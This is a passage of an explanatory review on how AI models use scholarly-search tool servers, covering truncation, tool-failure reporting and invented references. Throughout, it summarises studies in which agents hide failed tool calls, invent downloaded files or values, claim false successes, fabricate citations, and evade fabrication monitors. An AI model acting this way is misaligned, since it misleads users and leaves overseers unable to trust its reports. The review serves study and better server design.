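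When *Paper Search MCP* reads an arXiv PDF that is invalid, encrypted or made only of images, it returns an error instead of empty text. Its command-line version also checks that a download is a PDF and not a saved error page. Neither check establishes that the file is complete or the right paper.

### Fitting the text into the context window

An 8,000-word paper takes up roughly 11,000 tokens, so a context window of 200,000 tokens can hold about 18 such papers. Listing Dunkel's 1,833 tools in full would leave room for only five. Some models have much larger windows, but longer inputs still cost more and take more time.

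Servers therefore shorten what they return. The simplest method is to stop after a fixed number of characters, which keeps the abstract and introduction but cuts the end of the paper, where authors usually discuss limitations. Another method is to return sections on request. `extract_sections` does this by looking for headings in the PDF. It can mislabel sections if the layout is unusual, but it reports when it has cut text.

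Servers shorten metadata too. The papers-mcp server saves space by leaving reference lists out of its search results, so a model has to request a paper's full record to get them. A model that skips this request could treat the references as missing from the catalogue.

### Whether access improves answers

*Help or Hurdle?* (Song, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether MCP tools help models. Six models, including GPT-4, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-V3, had access to 30 sets of tools, such as web search, Wikipedia and the calculation service Wolfram Alpha. The study took around 20,000 API calls and cost over $6,000.

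One part used 160 questions that needed outside information, such as current weather or facts about obscure companies. When the question didn't mention tools, GPT-4 called a suitable one 10% of the time and Claude 4 38%. After a second message from the user, these rates rose to 34% and 86%. Llama 4 called a suitable tool every time in both settings.

To measure accuracy, the researchers used 25 existing datasets of text completion, exam questions and programming problems. They told the models to use the tools and compared the results with those of the same models working without them. Accuracy fell by an average of 9.5% with the tools.

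| Type of task | Average change with MCP |
|---|---|
| Text completion | −1.4% |
| Reasoning and exam questions | −10.2% |
| Programming | −17.0% |

The 9.5% is the average of these three figures, so two programming datasets count for as much as 21 reasoning datasets. Some of the percentages are also hard to reproduce. Qwen 2.5's programming scores fell from 0.82 to 0.61 and from 0.79 to 0.38, an average drop of about 39%, but the text gives 48.1%. The reported increase in input ranges from 3.25 to 236.5 times, but the token totals for the lowest case, 170,000 with MCP and 40,000 without, give a ratio of 4.25.

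The larger limitation of the study by Song and colleagues is its choice of tasks. A model doesn't need to look anything up to finish a how-to article or write a short Python function, so most of what the tools returned was probably a distraction. Kinjo and colleagues instead asked questions about the contents of life-science databases, and access to a server greatly improved the answers. Together, the results suggest that retrieval helps when the source contains the answer and can hurt when it doesn't. The models Song and colleagues tested are also more than a year old, and newer ones may be better at ignoring irrelevant text.

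### How many of 100 DOIs yield full text

Suppose a model has a list of 100 DOIs and a server that uses only open copies. In the illustrative calculation below, only the conversion rate has a source (OpenAlex's 43 million XML files from 50 million PDFs). The other rates are assumptions.

| Step | Assumed success rate | DOIs remaining | What the model has for those that drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
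| The DOI resolves | 96% | 96 | Nothing, for 4 |
| An open copy exists | 50% | 48 | Metadata and perhaps an abstract, for 48 |
| The file converts to text | 86% | 41 | Metadata and perhaps an abstract, for 7 |
| The text is complete | 90% | 37 | Part of the text, for 4 |

The model gets the complete text of 37 papers and part of another 4. For 55 papers it has an abstract at best. The metadata is still enough for it to write a correct reference for all 96 DOIs that resolve.

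The number of complete papers the model gets depends mostly on the share with an open copy, which varies by field and year. If that share were 30%, the model would get 22 complete papers, and at 70% it would get 52. A subscription to a publisher's server would raise the number, and blocked downloads would lower it. Some of the complete texts would be preprints of the articles that the DOIs identify.

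## What models do when a paper cannot be fetched

In the illustrative calculation above, a server gets the complete text of 37 out of 100 papers. For the other 63, what the model tells the user depends heavily on how the server presents the failure. The server can return an explicit error, an empty result, or part of the paper in a form that looks complete.

Suppose a user asks whether the trial of brisk walking caused any injuries.

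| What the server returns | What an honest model should report | What would mislead the user |
|---|---|---|
| An error: the download timed out | It couldn't get the paper, so it can't answer from it | "The trial caused no injuries" |
| An empty result: a search for injuries in walking trials finds no papers | Which database and search terms it used, and that they found nothing | "Nobody has studied this" |
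| Part of the paper: an abstract that doesn't mention injuries | It read only the abstract, which doesn't mention injuries | "The authors reported no injuries" |

The model can still add what it remembers from training, as long as it tells the user that this is where the information comes from.

### Failures with and without an error status

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 1,024 questions about 16 kinds of fictional company system, such as banking, stock control and medical results. Each question asked for an exact value that only a tool could supply, such as the balance of a particular account. The model had to call the tool, and every call, including retries, returned the same unusable response. Some responses had the status "error", while others had the status "ok" but a missing or useless value.

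Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers. An answer counted as dishonest if it gave a value without a warning, or if it declined for an invented reason, such as a policy against disclosing balances. The main analysis covers the 688 questions that matched the tool's described capabilities. Under a prompt typical of deployed products, 14.1% of answers were dishonest.

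| Response from the tool | Status | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Server error or timeout | error | 0.0% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
| Corrupted value, such as "#Zx!!" | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated information | ok | 18.6% |
| Needed field missing | ok | 14.0% |
| Empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| Response that stops before the value | ok | 3.5% |

Some of these answers would be easy to spot as wrong, because repeating "#Zx!!" as the account balance counted as fabrication. But the researchers found only one response in 5,111 that warned a value might be unreliable.

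The rate also depended on the prompt. It fell to 10.2% when the researchers removed the typical prompt's instruction to base the answer on the value from the tool. Sethi and colleagues also tried the prompts that come with three frameworks for building AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in several steps. The rates were 24.7% for CrewAI, 13.4% for LlamaIndex and 12.1% for smolagents. CrewAI's prompt has the firmest instruction to give a final answer, which may explain its higher rate. The comparison is rough, though, because the CrewAI and LlamaIndex tests used a simpler set-up. The researchers checked the prompts of nine frameworks and found no instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

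The best remedy was an instruction to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before the answer, which cut dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9%. When the model was told to check the tool's output but given no way to declare failure, 6.5% of answers were dishonest. The status line also helped with the frameworks' own prompts, although 4% to 6% of answers were still dishonest. Every call in the benchmark failed, so the results don't measure how often a model with this instruction would declare failure after a successful call.

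Literature servers should therefore report an error whenever a fetch fails. Models report explicit errors well, but they often don't report a failure when the server returns an empty result instead, as *Paper Search MCP* can for BASE. The experiment tested a status field inside the response, not MCP's `isError` flag, which should have a similar effect if the host passes it on.

### Why an error message may not be enough

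The account balances were fictional, so the model had no other way to get them. But the model may remember a published paper or find a summary of it online.

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models as agents on 200 tasks that they could not complete as asked. They could search the web and list local files. GPT-5 judged whether each final answer disclosed the problem.

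| Obstacle | Behaviour | Average rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool is broken | Answers without disclosing it | 63% | 28–98% |
| The file doesn't contain the answer | Answers without disclosing it | 76% | 55–90% |
| The file is unreadable, but one with a similar name isn't | Silently uses the other file | 54% | 3–90% |
| There is no download tool | Doesn't report the failed download | 72% | 30–98% |
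| There is no download tool | Invents the file | 22% | 5–43% |
| The document doesn't exist online | Doesn't report that it is missing | About 60% | 0–83% |
| The document doesn't exist online | Invents the file | About 45% | 0–70% |

In the download tasks, the user asked the agent to find a document online, save it under a given name and usually do something with it. Some agents wrote the document themselves, saved it under that name and reported a successful download. These invented documents included medical records and policy reports. The researchers counted an agent as honest if either its answer or the file hinted that the content was synthetic. GPT-5 often wrote such files but labelled them, so it was counted as dishonest in 0% of cases where the document didn't exist. An invented paper would be especially harmful in a literature review, because an agent could later quote it and cite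 it under a real title.

The format of the answer affected these rates. Many tasks required a choice from a list or a reply in a fixed structure. Without that requirement, the share of unreported failures fell from 88% to 48% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus and from 95% to 73% for Kimi K2. Explicit instructions to report problems and not to guess also helped, but the three models that received them still left between 25% and 50% of failures unreported.

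These models are from 2025 or earlier, but some newer ones behave similarly under pressure. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, by giving them a request and a visible tool failure. Across 100 tasks, 22.8% of responses claimed a success that hadn't happened. In the three models tested first, the rate was 85% when the user demanded a choice between fixed options, and close to zero for neutral or urgent requests. The tasks also differed, so the demand for a choice may not be the only cause. A plain instruction to be transparent reduced the overall rate to 9.3%. Requiring separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action reduced it to 0.8%.

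Researchers often use models to fill in tables with a row for each trial and a yes-or-no column for something like injuries. Neither "yes" nor "no" is a correct entry when the model couldn't open the paper. Adding "paper not retrieved" as a third option takes almost no effort, and these results suggest that it would prevent many false entries.

An error message can also help the model get the paper. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, tested five OpenAI models that could act only through a server's tools, and varied the error message the models received when a call reached a rate limit.

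| Error message | Tasks recovered |
|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 59% |
| The cause alone | 5% |
| The cause and "Wait before retrying." | 6% |
| The cause and an instruction to wait a few seconds and call the named tool again | 88% |

The vague first message worked better than a clear statement of the cause, presumably because the models tried again. GPT-6 Astra was especially literal about instructions it couldn't carry out. In trials where a login had expired, it always had a login tool. It recovered in 75% of these trials when the message gave only the cause, but in 6% when the message also told it to run a terminal command.

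Literature servers can reach rate limits often, particularly if all their users' requests give Crossref the same email address. The servers' error messages should therefore name the exact call to repeat. The recovery rate might be lower than 88% in practice, because the repeated call always worked immediately in this test.

### Searches that return nothing

An empty result may mean that no paper matches, or that the server couldn't interpret the query. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) gives an example from a commercial service for finding people. A search with the job level "vp" returned 28,417 people, while "vice_president" returned no results and no error message. A search for papers could fail in the same way if a model filters by "clinical trial" and the catalogue uses another term.

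Li and colleagues gave 12 models ordinary tasks on live services, and 94 sessions ended with an empty result. In 41% of these, the model told the user that nothing matched, and in 12% it invented a figure. The models tried another search term in 11 sessions but never found the right one. One filter's description gave a single example of an accepted term, and the models chose a wrong term in all 88 attempts. When the researchers listed every accepted term in the tool's input schema, the models chose a wrong term in none of 89 attempts. So when a filter has a fixed vocabulary, the server can prevent false empty results instead of relying on the model to notice them.

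Sometimes a tool returns an empty result without the reason for it. ClinicalTrials.gov displays "No Results Posted" for a trial whose results are not yet available. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, found that a tool for the site returned a success status and an empty list of outcomes, without that notice. A model could easily conclude that the trial had measured nothing. The researchers confirmed 91 silent failures in tools for 15 scientific databases, and traced 77 of them to the databases' own interfaces or the code that wraps them. They looked where documentation already suggested a problem, so these numbers don't give a failure rate.

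Searches by topic have almost the opposite problem, because a search engine usually returns its closest matches even when none is relevant. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested whether models stop if the tool instead reports that it found nothing reliable. They took 557 questions answerable from Wikipedia and removed the relevant articles from the search index, so the right response was "unknown". The table shows how often models gave that response, averaged over two sets of questions.

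| Model | Normal search results | Message that the search found nothing reliable | Normal results, with a system prompt to answer "unknown" without evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 94% | 19% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 100% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 57% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 3% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 4% | 21% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | 1% | Not tested |

The message worked very well for the two Qwen models and moderately well for Haiku. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered from memory instead. They were right in 39% of cases without any passage to support the answer, and wrong in up to 43%. The true error rate may be lower, because the automatic scoring was strict. When Search-R1, a small model trained to search, answered wrongly after such a message, 72% of the time its reasoning described a finding that no search had returned.

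Wording mattered for the models that responded, Haiku and the two Qwen models. They answered "unknown" 79.5% of the time when given a bare code for "no result", 83.7% when given an explanation, and 92.5% when the message also suggested searching differently or answering "unknown". With a warning above the irrelevant passages, they answered "unknown" only 29.2% of the time, compared with 24.4% for normal results. A server that finds nothing relevant should therefore withhold the passages rather than return them with a warning.

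A failed topic search is hard for a server to detect. The most sensitive detector in the study, a language model that judged the passages, caught 61% to 71% of the unanswerable questions for Qwen3-8B but also blocked 28% to 36% of the answerable ones. A failed DOI lookup is much easier to detect, because the lookup either returns a copy of the paper or does not.

### Partial text that looks complete

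Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four models 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. In each faulted run, they disrupted one type of tool call with one of nine faults, then compared the final answer with the truth. They counted an answer as fabricated if it asserted wrong or unsupported values. The results cover 2,100 runs.

| Model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
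|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

Models fabricated most often after a fault called partial success, in which a call returned some of the data and no error. They did so in 38.3% of these runs, compared with 15.3% when the system denied permission and 14.7% after a timeout. Even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27.2% of its partial-success runs. In one case, a call returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported their sum, 32,000, as "total revenue across all rows", when the true figure was 48,750.

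These rates probably understate the problem, since the fault changed nothing in about a quarter of the partial-success runs. In a separate test, the researchers kept the task and the faulty call the same and varied only what the call returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with an explicit denial.

Sethi and colleagues found almost the reverse, with only 3.5% dishonest answers when the response stopped early. But their responses stopped before the one value the user had asked for, so the gap was obvious, whereas a model can still calculate a total from half a sales table. Papers can fail in either way. An abstract leaves a visible gap if the user wants a number that appears only in the results section, but it is enough for a model to write a confident answer about what the paper concluded.

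Agents also fabricated more often in runs where they retried a failing call at most once (20.7%) than in runs with three or more retries (7.0%). This gap doesn't show that retrying prevents fabrication, because Kaynar and colleagues counted only retries of calls that visibly failed. Calls that returned partial results didn't visibly fail, so those runs automatically fell into the low-retry group. After permission and login errors, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried. Repeating a call that returned partial results would only have returned degraded data again. The agents erred by accepting the first response as complete, which the researchers call silent ingestion.

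Neither of the study's main remedies did much to reduce fabrication when tools returned only partial data. An instruction never to fabricate lowered the overall rate from 17.3% to 13.7%, but the rate for partial data rose from 38% to 40%. The other remedy was a monitor that combined a stronger model with code that checked whether the values in an answer appeared in the tools' output. It lowered the overall rate from 17.3% to 10.8%, but the rate for partial data only fell from 38.3% to 32.1%. With the code checks alone, the rate for partial data was 40.7%. A total calculated from half the rows passes these checks because it agrees with the rows the agent received.

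Literature servers routinely fail to return the text a model requested. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) describes a tool that lets an agent request one section of a paper and returns the abstract if no heading matches. The tool also limits each read to 12,000 characters, about 41% of the typical paper's body. If a model requests the limitations and receives the abstract, the DOI will be correct and every sentence the model writes may match the abstract, even though it never received the section it requested.

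A model that reads only a paper's abstract may overstate the findings, even if it reports the abstract accurately. According to *PARNESS* (2026), an abstract compresses a paper's body by a factor of 30 to 50. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly papers stated their main result in each section. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion.

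### Truncation notices and a field for reading depth

A server's output can state what is missing. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, tested this in an archive of 17,807 historical documents. One search tool reported "Found 20 document(s)" when 4,772 matched, because it returned at most 20. Another reported searching a document's full text after scanning only the first million characters. Jeffries gave Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro the same results both with the original wording and with wording that stated these limits.

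| Missing information | Answers with unsupported claims, original wording | With the limits stated |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the text the tool searched | 100% | 8% |
| How many documents matched | 62% | 0% |
| That a page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Which numbering system an identifier belonged to | Almost 100% | 94% |

The revised wording sometimes included instructions as well as facts, so the facts alone might have had a smaller effect. The new wording barely helped with identifiers. When users asked for the number of a scanned page and the output contained only a document number, the models usually gave the document number, even when it was labeled. Models may likewise attach a preprint's DOI to the journal article, even when the server labels the DOI as the preprint's.

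The notices also helped models detect false answers. Jeffries asked three models whether false answers about search coverage, totals and page estimates agreed with the tool's output. They accepted the answers 90 times out of 90 when the output had its original wording, and rejected them 90 times out of 90 when it stated its limits. A checker that sees only an abstract has the same difficulty as the models given the original wording, since it can't know what the rest of the paper contains.

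A notice works better if it includes a next step. In *TurnCost* (2026), a study of coding agents, 76.9% of agents' next actions narrowed the query after a truncation notice that explained how, compared with 44.0% after a notice without that advice. The second figure is based on only 50 notices, and the two kinds of notice may have appeared in different situations. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) cites work by Petrova and colleagues which found that agents also rarely request the rest of an overlong response.

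The server should also put the notice at the start of its response. The host may shorten the response after the server sends it, and a notice at the end of a long paper could be lost. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) reports that one system with a limit of 6,000 characters shortened 3,827 of 11,189 tool results. One field in the shortened results reached the model in 4.7% of calls, and another in 99.3%.

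None of these experiments tested a field for reading depth, although the results for error statuses and truncation notices suggest that it would help. A fuller version of *Paper Search MCP*'s labels for ScienceDirect articles, with invented field names, might look like this:

```json
{"reading_depth": "selected passages",
 "characters_returned": 12000,
 "characters_total": 29000,
 "sections_missing": ["Results", "Limitations"],
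 "next_step": "Call extract_sections for the missing sections"}
```

The server can fill in these fields when it shortens the text itself. If the PDF conversion stopped early, the server may not detect the missing text and would then label the fragment as full text.

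## Invented references, altered records and dead links

A model that couldn't fetch a paper can still write a reference to it. It may copy the details from a catalogue record, or it may produce them from what it learned in training, in which case the paper may not exist. Tests of such references usually check only whether they are real and correct, so a model could get a perfect score without reading any of the papers.

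### How a model writes a reference from memory

A language model writes one token at a time, each time picking one that is likely to follow the text so far. In a reference, the first author's name makes certain co-authors and subjects more likely, the subject makes certain title words more likely, and the title makes certain journals more likely. Each choice can be plausible even if no such paper exists, because generation doesn't include checking the finished reference against a catalogue.

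*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) gives an example from marketing. When asked for papers on a method of scoring customers by their purchases, GPT-4.1 offered a nonexistent paper, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with four authors, a journal, a volume and page numbers. Some of the authors, the start of the title and the journal are real but come from different works, and the model made up the rest.

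The same process can reproduce a reference exactly if the model saw it often enough in training. Niimi asked GPT-4.1, without web search, for five papers on each of 20 topics in computer science, and checked the 100 references by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 described a real paper with some wrong details, and 17 matched no known paper. References to highly cited papers were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.75 between accuracy and the logarithm of the citation count. The model was fairly good at titles and first authors even for less cited papers, but it rarely got the co-authors or the journal right for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations. Niimi attributes this to people often mentioning a paper by its title and first author, while the other details seldom appear outside reference lists.

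Niimi also argues that the model recalls papers almost word for word once they have more than about 1,200 citations. That threshold doesn't seem to hold in every case, because one of the wrong references is to "Generative adversarial networks", a 2020 article with 19,612 citations. Its lead author had also published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014. GPT-4.1 produced "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives" and dated it 2023, apparently merging the two papers and adding a phrase typical of surveys.

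The accuracy of the year was unrelated to citation count. Niimi suggests that the model generates a year based on when a topic was popular, but the prompt could also be responsible. It specified recent papers, and its template contained the year 2023, which appears in all four wrong references that Niimi analyses in detail.

### Twenty-six models without search

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked the models for the missing reference's title, authors, journal, year, and DOI or PMID. The models came from eight developers, were released between March 2023 and May 2026, and worked without web search. A program then searched for each title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar.

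| Outcome | Share of 24,518 responses |
|---|---|
| Invented: none of the four indexes had the title | 55.4% |
| Real paper, with a DOI or PMID that led to it | 30.9% |
| Real paper, but no identifier that led to it | 12.0% |
| The model declined to give a reference | 1.7% |

Only 14.9% of responses were correct in every field. The five models released in 2026 did better, with 35.3% invented and 31.8% fully correct. The average depends heavily on which models the researchers chose, since the invention rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model. Among each developer's models, the smallest returned the fewest real papers with a working identifier.

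The method may have raised these rates somewhat. Fifty of the passages were published with an invented reference, so there may be no real paper that fits them well. The program also required titles to be at least 90% similar, so it could count a real paper with a badly garbled title as invented.

When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, the journal was correct 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the author list only 51.7%. Models usually got the first author right and made up the others, which fits Niimi's finding about co-authors. A citation style that prints only the first author and "et al." would hide most of these errors.

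| Model | Real paper with a working identifier | Authors correct, when the paper was real | Every field correct, out of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

A test that checked only whether the papers existed would have ranked these three models as nearly equal.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invention mainly because it declined 52.1% of requests, on the grounds that it couldn't give reliable details. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9%, and the other 24 models almost never declined. When Opus 4.8 answered, it invented 21.3% of its references, compared with 13.0% for Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined. Its refusals therefore didn't remove most of its risky answers. Even so, a refusal is much less harmful than an invented reference, because the user knows to look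 elsewhere.

### How the request affects the references

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, varied the wording of the request. Ten small and mid-sized models, again without search, produced 69,557 references on topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. When the prompt asked for recent advances, 74.1% of the references failed Naser's check, compared with 55.0% when it asked for the most important papers, and every model did worse on recent work. Recent papers are rarer in training data or missing from it, so the models had less to recall.

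Both of those rates are well above the 42% for the whole dataset, probably because some of the other prompts gave the models a list of candidate papers, and copying a title is easier than recalling one. The free-recall prompts also told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed and to list at least eight. A model that can recall only five papers on a topic can't follow both instructions, so users who want reliable references are better off not setting a minimum.

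Naser scored each reference out of 100 for how well its title, authors and year matched a catalogue record, and counted everything below 80 as hallucinated. The resulting hallucination rates run from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of the references counted as hallucinated were altered records, or real papers that the matching program failed to recognise. Of these references, 58% scored between 65 and 79, and when another model searched the web for a sample of 75 in that range, it found that 71 were real. Only 6% of all the references counted as hallucinated resembled no known paper. With a cut-off of 65, the rates run from 9.3% to 23.8%.

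The models gave no references in 3,030 responses to a control prompt that told them not to cite any papers. Naser also concludes from this that prompts cause models to fabricate references, but the result shows only that the models followed the instruction. It doesn't show what they would do if nobody mentioned references.

Repeating a request helped separate real references from invented ones. When a model gave a reference in only one of three attempts at the same prompt, the paper was real 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% when it gave the reference at least twice. Agreement between models helped too. Only 16.5% of the titles that a single model gave were real, compared with 95.6% of those that three or more gave. If these counts include the prompts with candidate lists, some of the agreement comes from the lists. Filtering by agreement between models also favours famous papers, which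 several models are likely to reproduce, and would exclude many obscure papers that exist. Looking up each title in Crossref is easier than asking three times and checks more directly whether the paper exists.

### What web search fixes

Search greatly reduces outright invention, but older models with search still altered many records. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (Hell, Vovk and colleagues, 2026) tested three mid-2025 systems with web search by asking them to find literature for eight research projects. The researchers checked the 641 references that their human experts had not also chosen.

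| System | References | Correct | Altered | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 139 | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 196 | 23% | 76% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 306 | 19% | 75% | 7% |
| All three | 641 | 33% | 64% | 3% |

The first author was wrong most often, followed by the title. Deep Research, which searches in many steps before it answers, did far better than the other two, so accuracy depends on how a system searches as well as whether it can search.

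In July 2026, Hell and colleagues repeated one of the projects with ChatGPT Pro 5.5, and all 40 of the references they checked were correct. This is a clear improvement, but the sample is small. A system that got 5% of its references wrong would still produce 40 correct ones in a row about 13% of the time.

In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) examined individual fields in BibTeX entries. BibTeX is a text format many scientists use for the references in their papers. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing, and asked for a BibTeX entry for each. All three models had web search and used it for 97.4% of the entries.

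The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were correct throughout. Most errors were omissions. Of all fields, 10.1% were missing, 1.8% were invented and 1.0% came from a different paper. The other incorrect fields were partly right. These figures slightly overstate accuracy, because an author field counted as correct if the first author's surname was right. When the researchers required every surname, the field's accuracy fell from 90.7% to 79.6%.

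| Papers | All fields correct, on average | DOI correct | Page numbers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly cited, 2010–2022 | 92.7% | 90.0% | 93.2% |
| Rarely cited, 2015–2025 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% |
| Recent, 2025–2026 | 65.0% | 52.2% | 41.4% |

Rao and Callison-Burch take the difference in accuracy between old and new papers as evidence that models rely on memory even when they can search. They describe models finding the right paper and then seeming to write the entry from memory instead of copying it. That probably happens, but search engines may also have covered the newest papers poorly. GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for 2025 papers to 34.6% for 2026 papers, although its knowledge ends before 2025. Gemini got 83.4% of the fields right for recent papers, compared with 57% for GPT-5 and 55% for Claude, which suggests that the quality of the search tool makes a large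 difference.

To correct the entries, the researchers built clibib, a small program that takes an identifier or a title and fetches the publisher's record through the reference manager Zotero, with Crossref as a backup. They tried two ways of using it.

- **During writing.** GPT-5 and Claude could call clibib while they composed an entry. The share of correct fields rose from 80.9% to 85.3%, but 4.8% of the fields that had been right became wrong.
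- **In a separate revision.** Each model wrote its entry as before, a program fetched the record, and the model then corrected its entry against the record. Across all three models, the share of correct fields rose from 83.6% to 91.5%, and fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. Only 0.8% of the fields that had been right became wrong.

A separate revision step gives the model a simpler task, which may explain why there were fewer new errors. But the comparison somewhat favors revision, because the program looked up each paper by the web address or DOI stored in the benchmark, while a model that called clibib during writing had to find these itself. The revision method would probably work less well for a user who knows only the title.

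Some errors remained because clibib found no record. It found none in 11% of the lookups that models made during writing, and failed more often for recent papers. In other cases the model had chosen the wrong paper, and clibib returned an accurate record of that paper.

### Sending records straight to a file

Even in the revision test, a model wrote the final entry. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (Szeider, 2026) describes MCP-DBLP, a protocol server that does this instead of the model. It searches DBLP, a bibliography of more than 6 million computer science publications. A researcher can write a draft with rough notes such as "Devlin paper from 2018", and the model finds each paper and builds the reference list.

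Many other servers return a formatted reference as text, which the model then has to repeat and may change. MCP-DBLP works more like an online shop:

1. The model searches DBLP. Each result includes a key, which is DBLP's own identifier for the record.
2. The model adds a paper to a collection by sending its key and a short label for use in the draft.
3. The server fetches the record from DBLP, inserts the label and stores the result.
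4. When the model has added every paper, it asks for an export. The server writes the collection to a file and tells the model only where the file is.

For the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models, the model would send something like this:

```json
{"name": "add_bibtex_entry",
 "arguments": {"dblp_key": "conf/nips/VaswaniSPUJGKP17",
               "citation_key": "vaswani2017"}}
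```

The model doesn't write the paper's authors, title or DOI, so it can't misspell a name or leave out a page number. It could still mistype the key, so it adds each paper as soon as it finds it, while the key is still recent in the conversation. If the key doesn't exist, the server returns an error and the model can try again.

The collection of papers belongs to a session, so a server written for the July 2026 version of MCP would need to give the model a handle for the collection instead.

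To test the server, Szeider took 104 papers from DBLP and wrote a vague description of each. Some had full author names and years, while others had little more than a topic, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to produce the right BibTeX entry for each paper in three set-ups. In the first, it could use only web search. In the second, it searched DBLP through the server and wrote the entries itself. In the third, it searched DBLP the same way, but the server exported the records. Szeider ran the experiment three times and averaged the results.

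| Result | Web search | DBLP, model writes the entry | DBLP, server exports the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect match | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Details missing | 11.9% | 36.5% | 0.0% |
| Authors missing | 4.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Details altered | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The altered details in the web search results were plausible. Claude changed an unfamiliar name, Ma'mon Abu Hammad, to Manal Abu Hammad, and invented page numbers that it couldn't find. With access to DBLP, Claude altered no details in this test, even when it wrote the entries itself, presumably because it could see the correct values. It often left out the DOI, volume or page numbers, but exporting entries directly from DBLP prevented these omissions. If we count every entry that named the right paper and contained no wrong value, even if it was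 incomplete, the entries Claude wrote using DBLP scored 83.6% and the direct export scored 82.7%.

The wrong paper appeared in 15% to 19% of cases in every set-up. The export can't fix this because the server fetches the record for whatever valid key the model sends, even if the key belongs to the wrong paper. The description "Chaki ieee25", for example, matched several papers in DBLP. If Claude picked the wrong one, the server returned a complete and accurate reference to it. This kind of error is harder to notice than an altered record, where the title and the DOI may disagree.

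Szeider expects a model could avoid many of these errors by showing the user several candidates, which it couldn't do in the experiment because it worked alone. That would help a user who has a particular paper in mind more than one who wants any paper that supports a sentence, since the latter may not know which candidate is right either.

The test also favoured the server. Every paper was in DBLP, and an entry counted as perfect only if it matched DBLP's record, so a web result with different but acceptable details could lose points. Results may be worse in subjects without such a complete and tidy catalogue.

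The export protects only the reference list. If the model writes an author's name in the text of the draft, it still has to copy the name or generate it from memory. DBLP also supplies only metadata, so a model can produce a flawless reference list without reading any of the papers.

### Links that lead nowhere

Many AI systems cite a web address instead of a full reference. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, sorted the links in these systems' answers using the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They call a link non-resolving if it returns an error or the site doesn't respond. They call a non-resolving link stale if the archive has a copy of the page, since the page once existed, and hallucinated if it doesn't.

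The study covered ten systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, using their answers to 100 research questions. Eight were models that search the web as part of a single answer, and two were deep research agents, which search and read in many steps and then write a long report. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links did not resolve, and 3% to 13% were hallucinated.

| System | Links | Hallucinated | Stale |
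|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |
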